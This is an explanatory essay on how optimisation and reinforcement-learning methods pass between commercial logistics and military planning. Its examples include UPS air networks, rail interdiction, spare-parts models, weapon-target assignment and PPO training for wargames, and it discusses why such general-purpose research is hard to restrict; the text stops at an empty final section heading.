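# Dual-use optimisation and reinforcement learning: military planning, logistics and automation, and the difficulty of restricting general-purpose research

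## What optimisation methods are, and what dual use means

Optimisation methods are procedures for finding the best decision among many possible ones, such as which aircraft should fly which route, or in what order a van should visit a hundred addresses. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program makes a series of decisions and learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Companies and armed forces use both, drawing largely on the same published research. Technology with both civilian and military applications is usually called "dual-use". Governments already require export licences for many dual-use goods, and some researchers now propose restricting algorithms and trained AI models as well.

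In *Composite Variable Formulations for Express Shipment Service Network Design* (2002), Armacost, Barnhart and Ware described a way to plan the overnight air network of the parcel company UPS. The three worked at the US Air Force Academy, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and UPS. *Network design formulations for scheduling U.S. Air Force channel route missions* (Nielsen, Armacost and colleagues, 2004) applied the technique to the regular flights on which the Air Force's Air Mobility Command carries personnel and cargo around the world. Planners had been drawing up that schedule by hand every month. The standard formulation of the problem worked badly, as it had at UPS, and the same reformulation helped.

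It is less clear how much the Air Force got out of this. *An integer programming approach to support the US Air Force's air mobility network* (Koepke, Armacost and colleagues, 2008) describes a scheduler who still made the first draft by modifying last month's schedule, with no decision tool. UPS did rather better. *UPS Optimizes Its Air Network* reports that management credited savings of over 87 million dollars between 2000 and 2002 to a system that UPS and MIT specialists built for the company's air network.

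Why does a method developed for parcels need so little change to suit an air force? And if a government had wanted to prevent its military use, would it have had to restrict the equations, the article, the software or the customer?

### Objectives, constraints and solvers

An optimisation problem has an objective, which is the quantity to minimise or maximise, and constraints, which are the conditions a decision must meet. At UPS the objective was the cost of flying and owning aircraft. The constraints included the number of aircraft of each type, the landing capacity of each hub, and the times by which packages had to arrive. Each location also had to end up with as many aircraft of each type as it started with.

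In a linear program, the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums, and the decisions may take fractional values:

$$\min_x \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \le b, \; x \ge 0$$

Here $x$ lists the decisions, $c$ gives the cost of one unit of each, and each row of $A$, with its entry in $b$, gives one constraint. Computers routinely solve very large problems of this kind. An integer program also requires some of the decisions to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft to send, and this makes the problem much harder. The usual approach is to drop that requirement at first and solve the remaining linear program, called the relaxation. No whole-number plan can cost less than the relaxation's solution, so that cost is a lower bound. The search then splits the problem into cases and discards those whose bound is worse than the best plan found so far, which rules out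 very little when the bounds are weak.

Suppose 60 containers are waiting at an airport, an aircraft holds 100, and a flight costs 10,000 dollars. The relaxation allows 0.6 of a flight for 6,000 dollars, so the bound is 40 per cent too low. Armacost and colleagues found this problem throughout the UPS network, since packages rarely fill an aircraft exactly, and the balance rule spread the fractions from one route to the next. Their composite variable represents a group of flights with room for all the packages from some set of places. The planner then chooses whether to use the whole group. This raises the relaxed cost in the example to the full 10,000 dollars and prevents many of the fractional solutions. The method assumes that packages stay on their aircraft until they reach the hub.

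Some problems are too large or too messy even for this, so planners settle for heuristic search. A heuristic improves a plan through small changes, such as swapping two stops and keeping the swap if the route gets cheaper, but it does not guarantee the best plan. UPS routes its delivery drivers with a heuristic system called ORION. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* reports that ORION cost more than $295 million to build and deploy, and was expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year across 55,000 US drivers.

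A solver is software that takes any problem written in a standard mathematical form and returns a solution. For the programs above, its input is $c$, $A$, $b$ and a list of which decisions must be whole numbers. A row of $A$ might limit landings at a parcel hub or at an air base, and the two rows look alike once a planner has turned the limit into coefficients.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program observes the state of its surroundings (position, fuel, time remaining) at each step, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. It picks actions using a rule called a policy, which training adjusts to make the total reward as high as possible on average. That total is often written $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Learning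 takes a huge number of attempts, most of them bad, so developers usually train in a simulator, a program that imitates the surroundings and computes what each action leads to.

The learning algorithm contains nothing about delivery or combat; the simulator and the reward define the task. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that can perform a particular task, whereas a solver starts afresh on each new problem. A policy for landing a delivery drone is much more specific to one use than the algorithm that produced it.

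### Dual-use and general-purpose

Night-vision sensors are a straightforward example of dual-use technology. The *2012 Night Vision Assessment* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, separated products for military use only from products for both military and civilian markets. Regulators can measure what a sensor does. For one class of thermal camera, US licence terms depend on whether the device exceeds 60 frames a second or 111,000 detector elements.

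Even here, the licensing rules change over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) dropped a licence requirement for selling many such cameras to the militaries of close allies. The bureau had approved thousands of applications for these sales over a decade. Manufacturers abroad, including in China, were selling the cameras widely, and since the pandemic one of their most popular uses had been checking people for fever at building entrances.

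A shortest-path algorithm takes a set of points, some links between them and a non-negative number on each link, and finds the smallest total from a starting point to every other point. The numbers may be minutes of driving, but they may also measure danger. If a vehicle has an independent chance $p$ of getting through each stretch of road unharmed, putting $-\log p$ on that stretch's link makes the shortest path the route with the best chance of arriving unharmed. The algorithm is the same in both cases. It is "general-purpose" in the sense that its description names no application and it works on any problem of the right form.

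Researchers are still finding faster ways to compute shortest paths. For decades the standard method was Dijkstra's algorithm, which repeatedly takes the nearest unfinished point and updates its neighbours. Going through $n$ points in order of distance amounts to sorting them, which takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that takes fewer steps on networks of one-way links with few links per point. It avoids the full sort by narrowing the search to a small set of "pivots", and needs on the order of $m \log^{2/3} n$ steps for $m$ links. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Roditty and Kadria, September 2026) improved on the best known running time for networks of two-way links.

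For a million points, the 2025 result replaces a factor of about 20 with one of about 7, before overheads that could easily cancel the gain. The 2026 improvement is a factor of about 1.2. Either result seems unlikely to change how an army moves. Roditty and Kadria suggest further uses for the main tool in their proof, but these are also algorithms and data structures, such as compact routing schemes and approximate distance oracles. An official would have very little basis for classifying the paper as civilian or military.

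Writers on AI policy often treat "general-purpose" and "dual-use" as the same thing. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI the quintessential dual-use technology because it applies to everything. Applying to everything is different from having both military and civilian uses, and it creates a different problem for anyone drafting a rule. Dual use also comes in degrees. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) draws on two measures from arms-control scholarship: how easily an outsider can tell military activity from civilian, and how deeply the technology is integrated into legitimate industry. Missile silos are comparatively easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. A shortest-path algorithm is a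 harder case than the fermenter, because an inspector could read every line of it without learning whether its use was military or civilian.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about general-purpose AI models in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. When a model is described without its applications, regulators can base rules on little except technical properties such as model size and computing power, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. They favour regulating uses instead. Their reasoning about large AI models also applies to route planners, probably more strongly, because a shortest-path algorithm has no size worth measuring.

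### The forms in which a method travels

"The method" can reach a new user as several different things, and each gives a restriction something different to act on.

| Form | What the recipient gets | What a restriction could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The principle, for example "choose among groups of flights" | Teaching and conversation, and very little once the idea is known |
| Paper | Equations, proofs, test results | Publication, before it happens |
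| Code | A working solver or training program | Sale, release, download |
| Data | Maps, demand records, labelled images | Collection, sharing, sale |
| Model weights | The numbers a trained model has learned, which with its architecture make up the working model | Release of the file, and its security against theft |
| Access to a running service | Answers, while the supplier keeps the model | The customer's account |
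| Expert help | Judgement about how to set up, adapt and repair the system | Contracts, employment, travel |

Nobody can recall a published paper or a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas a supplier can close an account at any time. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how US export controls on strong encryption failed as the knowledge spread through academic publication and open-source software. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. The paper adds that experts who move to another country take their knowledge with them. The composite-variable technique seems to have spread at least as much through people as in print, since Armacost and Barnhart worked on both the UPS paper and the Air Force one.

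The forms also differ in how much they reveal about purpose. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that developers usually share basic machine-learning algorithms openly and that these have too many applications to tie to any one controlled item. Training data reveals more, because the way people select, label and package it reflects what the finished model is for. Many arms producers curate or commission their own data, which gives export officials something to examine.

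### Export controls and publication controls

An export control requires a licence before an item goes abroad or, under the US "deemed export" rule, before a foreign person in the United States receives controlled technology. Some requirements apply to items listed by technical description, and others apply to any item because of who will use it or how. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, an official summary of EU law, counts a researcher who transmits a dual-use item electronically as an exporter. A publication control keeps a result from being published at all. A government may classify the work or impose secrecy on a patent application, a funder may require review before publication, and a laboratory may decide not to publish. Export controls generally exempt basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain, as SIPRI notes, so publishing a method exempts it from most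 export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would prohibit research that might make AI systems more capable or more efficient to train.

### What each side fears

The oldest worry about dual use is that it could arm rivals. According to SIPRI, states and arms manufacturers increasingly look to civilian software and data for military systems. Adversaries also have the same access to published methods as anyone else.

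Two further worries apply to any military that uses these systems, including friendly ones. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends it, before anyone has decided to escalate. They also expect human judgement to erode while a human is formally still in charge, as when commanders defer to faulty planning advice from a system whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Much of this argument rests on scenarios, though the underlying weakness, a sharp drop in performance outside training conditions, is well documented. The paper covers only systems that need machine learning to function and that contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, which would include software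 that proposes whom to attack but not a cargo scheduler.

The same authors are just as worried about over-regulation. They expect governments that are unsure what AI can do to impose publication blackouts, travel restrictions on researchers and classification rules on university laboratories. SIPRI favours stronger export controls but concedes that covering every transfer of widely applicable data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Some of that disruption would affect civilian users. UPS, for example, uses ORION to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 100,000 tons a year, according to *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that its own camera rules had held back US exports while foreign competitors grew.

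People who favour restriction want different kinds. Those who mainly fear rivals want controls that bind foreigners and exempt the home military. Those who mainly fear escalation want limits on the home military too, which export licences do not provide. For both groups, the value of withholding a method depends heavily on counterfactual availability, meaning how soon a user would have obtained the method, or an equal substitute, if its developers had withheld it. If that would take a few months, withholding the method delays the user by only a few months, and civilian users have to wait as well.

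## Why commercial and military planners solve the same mathematical problems

A solver accepts only numbers, so planners have to take the subject out of a problem before a computer can work on it. Suppose depot A holds 30 units of something and depot B holds 20. Sites 1, 2 and 3 need 10, 25 and 15 units, which uses up the whole stock. Moving one unit costs:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
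| Depot A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Depot B | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Let $x_{A1}$ be the number of units that go from A to site 1, and so on. The planner then has a linear program with this objective:

$$\min \; 4x_{A1}+6x_{A2}+9x_{A3}+5x_{B1}+3x_{B2}+7x_{B3}$$

Each depot must ship exactly what it holds, each site must receive exactly what it needs, and no shipment can be negative.

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. If A had enough stock to supply all three sites, the total cost would be 325. Each unit that B supplies instead adds 1 to the cost at site 1, saves 3 at site 2 and saves 2 at site 3. B should therefore send all 20 of its units to site 2, which can take them all. This lowers the total cost by 60, to 265. A then sends 10 units to site 1, 5 to site 2 and 15 to site 3.

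The units in this problem could be pallets of groceries going from two warehouses to three shops, or tanks of fuel going from two ports to three air bases. Solvers also compute shadow prices, which measure how much the best cost would change if a limit moved slightly. Here, storing one more unit at B and one fewer at A would reduce the cost by 3. That figure is useful both to a grocer deciding where to rent space and to a quartermaster deciding where to store fuel.

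### Closing one route at a time

The same small problem can also show which roads matter. Close each route in turn and solve again:

| Closed route | Units it carried | New lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| A to 1 | 10 | 305 |
| A to 2 | 5 | No full plan; site 2 is 5 units short |
| A to 3 | 15 | 280 |
| B to 1 | 0 | 265 |
| B to 2 | 20 | 300 |
| B to 3 | 0 | 265 |

The traffic on a route is a poor guide to the effect of losing it. The route from A to 3 accounts for 135 of the original 265, yet losing it adds only 15. The route from A to 2 carries just 5 units, but nothing can replace it because site 2 needs 25 units and B has only 20. Losing that route would leave 5 units stranded at A.

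A grocery chain could use a program to find which road closure would most disrupt its deliveries, and so decide which road needs a backup. It would call this a resilience study. An army would do the same for its own supplies. For what military planners call interdiction, it could also enter its estimates of an enemy's depots and roads into the same program to find out which bridge to destroy.

The calculation also helps the defender. Moving five units from A to B in advance lowers the normal cost to 250 and ensures that every site gets its full supply if any single route closes. With the worst closure (B to 2), the cost is 305.

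### Air Force programs and Soviet plywood

Linear programming began as military planning. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalled working in 1946 as mathematical adviser to the US Air Force Comptroller, after five wartime years of planning with desk calculators. Hoping to keep him, colleagues challenged him to mechanise the work so that schedules of deployment, training and supply could be computed more quickly. The military called such a schedule a "program", which gave linear programming its name. Dantzig started from a civilian model, however, in which the economist Wassily Leontief described how each American industry uses the products of the others.

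INFORMS (2005), the professional society for operations research, dates the linear programming model to July 1947 and Dantzig's simplex method for solving it to the end of that summer. The Air Force had just set up a task force for this work, later named Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimal Programs), with Dantzig as a chief mathematician.

The constraints of a linear program define a region with flat sides, and if there is a best plan, at least one lies at a corner. The simplex method starts at one corner and follows an edge to a neighbouring corner with a lower cost. It stops when no neighbouring corner has a lower cost. In the depot problem, following an edge means opening an unused route and shifting shipments onto it until the shipments on some other route fall to zero.

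Dantzig's first model had no objective. Senior officers issued a long list of ground rules, and planners looked for a schedule that obeyed them. Dantzig thought at the time that this was unavoidable. There are $70!$ ways to assign 70 people to 70 jobs, more than $10^{100}$, so nobody could have compared them all, and defining "best" would have been useless. By 1981, standard software could find the best assignment in about a second.

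The first linear program solved with the simplex method, in 1947, had 9 constraints and 77 variables and took 120 person-days. Businesses soon adopted the method, and Dantzig dates the first commercial applications to 1951. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) puts commercial viability at about 1960, with oil companies as the main users.

The Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already arrived at much the same mathematics through civilian problems, after the laboratory of the Soviet Plywood Trust brought his institute a production problem. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), the English translation of a 1939 report, describes how he noticed that sharing work among machines, cutting timber with little waste, burning the right fuel in the right boiler, sowing crops and routing freight trains all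 led to "a single group of mathematical problems". In one example, seven machines make a two-part item. The shop finishes 77 items if each machine divides its day to make equal numbers of both parts, but 86 if each concentrates on the part it is relatively better at.

Kantorovich also believed that most of these problems belonged to the Soviet system and would seldom arise under capitalism, where owners made whatever sold at the best price. He was wrong. According to Dantzig, the Soviet Union neglected the proposal and the West learned of it only in 1959, by which time American companies were using the same mathematics. Kantorovich had developed it from a plywood production problem and Dantzig, independently, from air force scheduling, but nothing in the equations is specific to either use.

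### One railway, two objectives

Planners on both sides studied the Soviet rail network. In 1930 A. N. Tolstoi published a plan for carrying cargo from 10 sources to 68 destinations with the least total haulage, a larger version of the depot problem. Schrijver, in *On the history of the transportation and maximum flow problems*, ran Tolstoi's figures through modern software and found the plan was optimal.

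In 1955 T. E. Harris and Frank Ross, a retired general who had run US Army transport in Europe, wrote a secret report for the Air Force about how to stop trains on the same railways. Their model gave each link a capacity, the most it could carry in a day. A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the origins from the destinations. All the traffic has to cross every cut, so no flow can be larger than the capacity of the smallest one. Ford and Fulkerson, at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, proved the max-flow min-cut theorem, which states that the largest possible flow always equals the capacity of the smallest cut.

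The depot problem is another example. With the route from A to 2 closed, at most 45 units can arrive. The minimum cut consists of B's stock (20) and the needs of sites 1 and 3 (10 and 15), which also add up to 45. Someone trying to deliver as much as possible and someone looking for the bottleneck can therefore run the same calculation. If the numbers on the links instead stand for the effort needed to destroy each one, the minimum cut shows how to sever the network with the least effort.

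Harris and Ross modelled a railway network of 44 districts and 105 links. They found a flow of 163,000 tons from the Soviet Union into Eastern Europe and a cut of the same capacity, which they labelled "the bottleneck". Schrijver points out that Ford and Fulkerson later described this as a maximum-flow problem, although Harris and Ross had been looking for the cut.

The United States kept part of this work secret, but not the mathematics. Ford and Fulkerson published their paper in a Canadian mathematics journal in 1956 and posed the problem in terms of a rail network connecting two cities. At a conference in June 1955, a colleague, A. W. Boldyreff, presented the quick method that Harris and Ross used and said that a ten-year-old could learn it in a few minutes. Harris and Ross's report drew on secret CIA studies of the railways, and the Pentagon declassified it only in 1999, at Schrijver's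 request.

That division made sense because the authors thought the hard part was estimating the capacity of a single line. They called this "largely an art" and thought very few people could do it, whereas inexperienced assistants could do the sums. They also considered the simplex method but rejected it as cumbersome, adding that nobody could get data accurate enough to justify it.

### Spare parts for airliners and fighters

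Airlines and air forces both have aircraft that break down far from the main workshop, so both have to decide how many spare pumps and navigation computers to keep at each airfield. *METRIC*, a RAND report (Sherbrooke, 1966), set out a way to decide where to keep repairable spares when the US Air Force had about $5 billion invested in them.

When a part fails, the base mends it with some probability and otherwise sends it to a central depot and asks for a replacement. Either way the base is one unit short for a while. If it keeps $s$ spares, and $P(x)$ is the probability that $x$ units are away at a given moment, the expected number of backorders (aircraft positions with a part missing) is:

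$$B(s)=\sum_{x>s}(x-s)\,P(x)$$

Suppose one unit is away on average and failures are independent. With no spares the base averages 1.00 backorders, with one spare 0.37, with two 0.10 and with three 0.02. The first spare removes 0.63 of a backorder and the third only 0.08, so after one or two pumps, the next dollar would probably reduce backorders more if spent on another part. METRIC makes this comparison across all parts and bases. It also sets the depot's stock, which affects how long the bases wait.

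The best allocation of spares depends heavily on the objective. Supply managers often watch the fill rate, the share of requests they can meet at once. Sherbrooke found that maximising it puts nearly all the stock at the bases rather than the depot, so the few requests a base cannot meet at once wait a very long time. Maximising the fill rate also favours spares for parts that the base repairs quickly, whereas minimising backorders favours spares for parts that spend a long time at the depot.

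Later versions served both military and commercial fleets. The Air Force adopted the model in *A Model for a Multi-Item, Multi-Echelon, Multi-Indenture Inventory System* (Muckstadt, 1973) to set stock levels for the F-15 fighter. *Repairable Part Management* describes a system that American Airlines built for its fleet of over 400 aircraft. The system forecasts demand for each part and recommends the cheapest way to distribute stock among the airline's airports.

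By the 1990s the Air Force could learn from commercial airlines. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, compared them in *Best Management Practices* (1996). British Airways took 12 days to move a landing-gear component through the whole repair cycle, while the Air Force took at least 117 days, plus some unrecorded time. If such a part failed once every ten days, British Airways would have about one unit in the cycle at any moment and the Air Force about twelve, so the Air Force would have to buy more spares. The Air Force had possessed a sophisticated stock model for decades, but GAO blamed the delay on as many as 12 stopping points, poor inventory records and resistance to change. It recommended copying the airlines' repair and delivery practices.

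### Assigning weapons to targets

Some problems look military from the first line. In weapon-target assignment, a defender has $M$ interceptors and faces $N$ incoming threats, and must decide which interceptor to fire at which threat. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the textbook form:

$$\min_x \; \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij}=1 \text{ for each } i, \quad x_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

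The first sum runs over all $N$ threats and the product over all $M$ weapons. The planner places a value $V_j$ on stopping threat $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys it. The decision $x_{ij}$ is 1 if weapon $i$ is assigned to threat $j$ and 0 otherwise. A weapon not assigned to threat $j$ contributes a factor of 1, so the product is the probability that the threat survives, if the shots succeed or fail independently. The sum is the expected total value of the surviving threats, and the constraint assigns each weapon to exactly one threat.

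This formula can also describe peaceful problems, such as the search for a lost hiker. Let $V_j$ be the probability that the hiker is in area $j$, and $p_{ij}$ the probability that search team $i$ would find the hiker there. The formula then gives the probability that the hiker stays lost, and the method for finding the best assignment of weapons finds the best assignment of search teams. Pytlak and colleagues group the problem with facility location and radiation treatment, and say that methods for solving one can be used on the others.

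Assigning interceptors to threats is much harder than the depot problem, because the value of each shot depends on the other shots. Suppose there are two interceptors, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and two threats worth 10 and 6. The first shot at the larger threat reduces the expected loss by 5 and a second reduces it by 2.5, while a first shot at the smaller threat reduces it by 3. The best plan is therefore to fire one interceptor at each threat. A table like the one for the depots has a single number for each pairing, so a planner using it would count both shots at the larger threat as worth 5 and send both interceptors there.

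Taking logarithms, which turned the safest-route problem into a shortest path, does not help with weapon-target assignment. It makes each threat's survival probability into a sum, but the objective adds up the probabilities themselves. Weapon-target assignment also lacks a convenient property of the depot problem, where some corner with the lowest cost is a whole-number plan whenever all the supplies and needs are whole numbers. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

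Researchers have nevertheless become very good at solving it. They choose among whole groups of weapons for each threat. The planner calculates in advance how much of a threat's value would survive a given group, and that figure becomes a coefficient in a linear objective. With 200 weapons there are more than $10^{60}$ possible groups, so the program starts with a few and uses shadow prices to look for another that would improve the plan. It adds that group, solves again and repeats until no such group exists. After this process, called column generation, the program searches for whole-number plans.

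The composite variables at UPS worked in much the same way. The number of aircraft was rounded up within each group of flights before the solver ran, just as the probabilities here are multiplied within each group of weapons. The literature also overlaps, since Pytlak and colleagues refer readers to work by Barnhart, who co-wrote the UPS paper, for the theory of column generation.

Pytlak and colleagues say that assigning 200 weapons to 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes when the problem is solved in its original form. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) reported exact answers in seconds to problems that had taken hours, and handled 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. When Pytlak and colleagues programmed this method, an ordinary desktop computer solved a case with 400 weapons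 and 400 targets in about half a second. Bertsimas and Paskov work at MIT, published the method openly, and discuss extending it to other assignment problems.

Real defenders can also fire, see which threats survive and fire again. Planning perfectly for every possible outcome is infeasible, since 100 threats that could each survive or be destroyed have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations. Pytlak and colleagues use a standard method from control engineering, in which the defender plans all the remaining stages, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again.

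### Solvers as products

Applying column generation to weapons took specialist work, but most planners never do such work because they can buy a ready-made solver. Each improvement to a solver reaches all its users, so an airline and an air force that run the same package can both compute schedules faster with the next version, without needing to understand what changed.

Between 2001 and 2020, solving linear programs became roughly 180 times faster, and solving integer programs, which involve whole-number decisions, became roughly 1,000 times faster. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* by running old and new solvers on the same problems. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 20, and better algorithms contributed a further factor of about 9 for linear programs and about 50 for integer programs. An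 integer program that once took a quarter of an hour would now typically take about a second. The speedups varied very widely between problems, and the averages understate the progress in algorithms because the old software could not finish some of the problems in any reasonable time.

For most of this history the leading solvers were Western, such as CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly that changed. The Chinese company Cardinal Operations launched COPT in 2019, and Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo had released their own solvers by 2022. Some of these now rank among the best for both linear and integer programs in the public benchmarks that Hans Mittelmann maintains at Arizona State University. One of the survey's authors works for Alibaba, but the rankings are Mittelmann's. A buyer who could not get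 an American solver would have alternatives, though benchmark problems cover only a small part of what planners need in practice.

### What does not carry over

A military user who obtains the algorithm still has to define its objective. UPS could express nearly everything in dollars. Dantzig joked that a commander asked for the goal will say "to win the war", and when pressed will say that the way to win is to build battleships, or bombers if the commander is in the Air Force. Weapon-target assignment has the same difficulty, because somebody has to set the values $V_j$ by deciding, for example, how many points a hospital is worth relative to a radar station. The textbook version also requires the defender to fire every weapon. Pytlak and colleagues remark that nobody does this in practice, and a commander who followed the optimal plan would have no weapons left for the second wave.

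Equations transfer between commercial and military planning more easily than data do. A parcel company observes its own network every day and can correct a wrong travel time by the end of the week. In peacetime, nobody observes $p_{ij}$, the chance of success, against an enemy's newest missile, and the best plan can depend on it. In the example with two interceptors, assigning one to each threat is best only when the chance of success is above 0.4. Below that, both should go to the larger threat. METRIC has a similar weakness because it assumes that demand for parts stays steady over a period such as six months. Planners can scale the forecast if they expect flying hours to double, but the mix of failures in a war may be very different from last year's.

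Secrecy makes this worse. UPS could bring in university specialists, let them see the real network and allow them to publish. An air force can do that for its routine cargo flights, but much less easily for its war plans or the performance of its interceptors. Pytlak and colleagues tested their methods on sample problems that other researchers had made available. These problems allow a fair comparison of running times, but they don't test whether a real air defence would work. Only tests with real users can show how well planning systems perform once soldiers use them.

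The biggest difference is that military planners face an opponent who reacts. Bad weather might close any of the six routes between the depots and the sites, usually with modest damage, but an enemy who has solved the same problem will close the route from A to 2, where the damage is greatest. The safest-route calculation fails for a similar reason. It treats the danger on each road as fixed, but if a convoy takes the safest road every morning, the enemy learns where to wait. Companies also have rivals who react, but usually by changing prices or schedules rather than by closing roads.

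In October 1947, Dantzig visited John von Neumann to describe the Air Force problem. Von Neumann conjectured that it was equivalent to the theory of two-player games, which he had set out in a book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a convoy can take either of two roads, and an ambush would destroy ten trucks on the first or five on the second. If the convoy always takes the second road, the enemy will wait there and destroy five trucks. If it chooses at random each day, taking the first road a third of the time, it loses about 3.3 trucks on average, wherever the enemy waits. A linear program can find those proportions, though a parcel company would rarely need them.

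The method needs a table of every move on both sides and the loss from each combination, and the enemy's goals must be exactly opposed to the convoy's. For air defence, Pytlak and colleagues judge that game-theory models need simplifications that take them far from real planning. Their own model lets the defender check the result of a shot and fire again, but the attackers do not change their tactics in response.

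## How reinforcement learning carries over from games and robots to military tasks

Von Neumann's theory of games would need a table of moves that nobody could write out for a real battle. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this table, because a program can learn by playing against a simulated opponent thousands of times. Researchers have used it for board games, drone races and simulated battles, sometimes with the same published algorithm. Its weakness is that the program learns only about the simulated enemy.

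### The training loop

Red Force Response is a planning tool that Frazer-Nash, a British consultancy, developed for a project of Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory. A Blue force commander enters a plan, and the tool searches for ways an enemy Red force could defeat it. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, a paper by Chance, Pender and colleagues published by NATO, describes each step of the tool's training.

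Developers first need a simulator. Chance and colleagues simulated an air attack on advancing armoured vehicles in RET, a simple open-source program that leaves out fuel, fatigue and morale. They simulated the defence of a stretch of coast in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial wargame that several armed forces use.

The developers then decide what the program observes, what it can do and what earns a reward. In the air attack, each Red unit receives nine numbers about every other unit it can detect, including its distance, type, side and remaining ammunition. At each step, which lasts ten simulated seconds, the unit can move in one of four directions or use its weapon. It earns a point for destroying a Blue unit, and every surviving Red unit earns another point if Red destroys all of Blue's armour. Each step also carries a small penalty.

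The program then plays the scenario repeatedly. Each complete run is called an episode, and in the first episodes the units act more or less at random. After each batch, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with good results more likely, and the program uses the new policy in the next batch. For the air attack, training ran for 40 million steps, with 128 copies of the scenario running at once.

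Training is meant to raise the discounted return, the total $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ in which later rewards count a little less. The choice of $\gamma$ matters a great deal in a long battle such as the air attack, which lasts up to 360 steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a victory on the last step counts, at the start, for less than 3 per cent of its full value, so the opening moves get hardly any credit for it. At 0.999 it counts for about 70 per cent, but learning becomes noisier because many more later events affect each score. Developers can also give smaller rewards along the way, as Chance and colleagues did for each Blue unit destroyed.

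### Proximal Policy Optimisation

If a few lucky wins change the policy too much, the next batch of episodes comes from a bad policy and contains little worth learning. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, limits how much one batch can change the policy.

For each action in the batch, PPO estimates an advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the rest of the episode went than usual from that situation. A second neural network learns to predict what is usual. PPO also computes a ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It then adjusts the policy to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

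$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a common setting, and the old policy fired a missile in some situation 10 per cent of the time. If firing went better than usual, the quantity rises as the probability of firing rises to 12 per cent, and raising the probability further doesn't increase it. If firing went worse than usual, the quantity rises as the probability falls to 8 per cent, and then stays flat. When an update has moved a probability the wrong way, taking the minimum stops the clip from having any effect, so the algorithm can still undo the mistake.

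Chance and colleagues took PPO from Stable-Baselines3, a free software library, and left most of its settings at their default values.

### One algorithm for a battle and a race

Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, also used PPO, to train a racing drone at Delft University of Technology.

| | Red Force Response, air attack | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Generic aircraft, missiles and sensors on a map | Equations for one drone's motors, drag and rotation |
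| Observations | Position, type, side and ammunition of other units | The drone's own estimated position, speed and orientation |
| Actions | Move or use a weapon, every ten simulated seconds | Commands to four motors, 500 times a second |
| Reward | Destroying Blue units quickly | Progress through the gates, with penalties for crashing or looking away from them |
| Update rule | PPO | PPO |

A team that moved from racing to air attack could keep the last row and would have to build the rest again.

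In self-play, another general technique, a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves along with it. The convoy in the earlier example can lose ten trucks on the first road or five on the second. If it trains against an enemy who always waits on the first road, it will learn to take the second every day and lose five trucks the first morning the enemy moves there. An ambusher that also learns will follow the convoy from road to road, which pushes both sides towards mixing their choices, although simple versions of self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies without settling.

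Exploration bonuses are also general-purpose. Red Force Response used one called curiosity, in which a separate network predicts the next observation and the program receives a bonus equal to the size of the prediction error. As situations become familiar, they become predictable and stop producing a bonus. The method works on any task with something to predict, but Chance and colleagues still had to adapt it to theirs by adding a penalty for leaving the area, mainly so that the bonus wouldn't lead Red's F-35 fighters off the relevant part of the map.

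### What Red Force Response achieved

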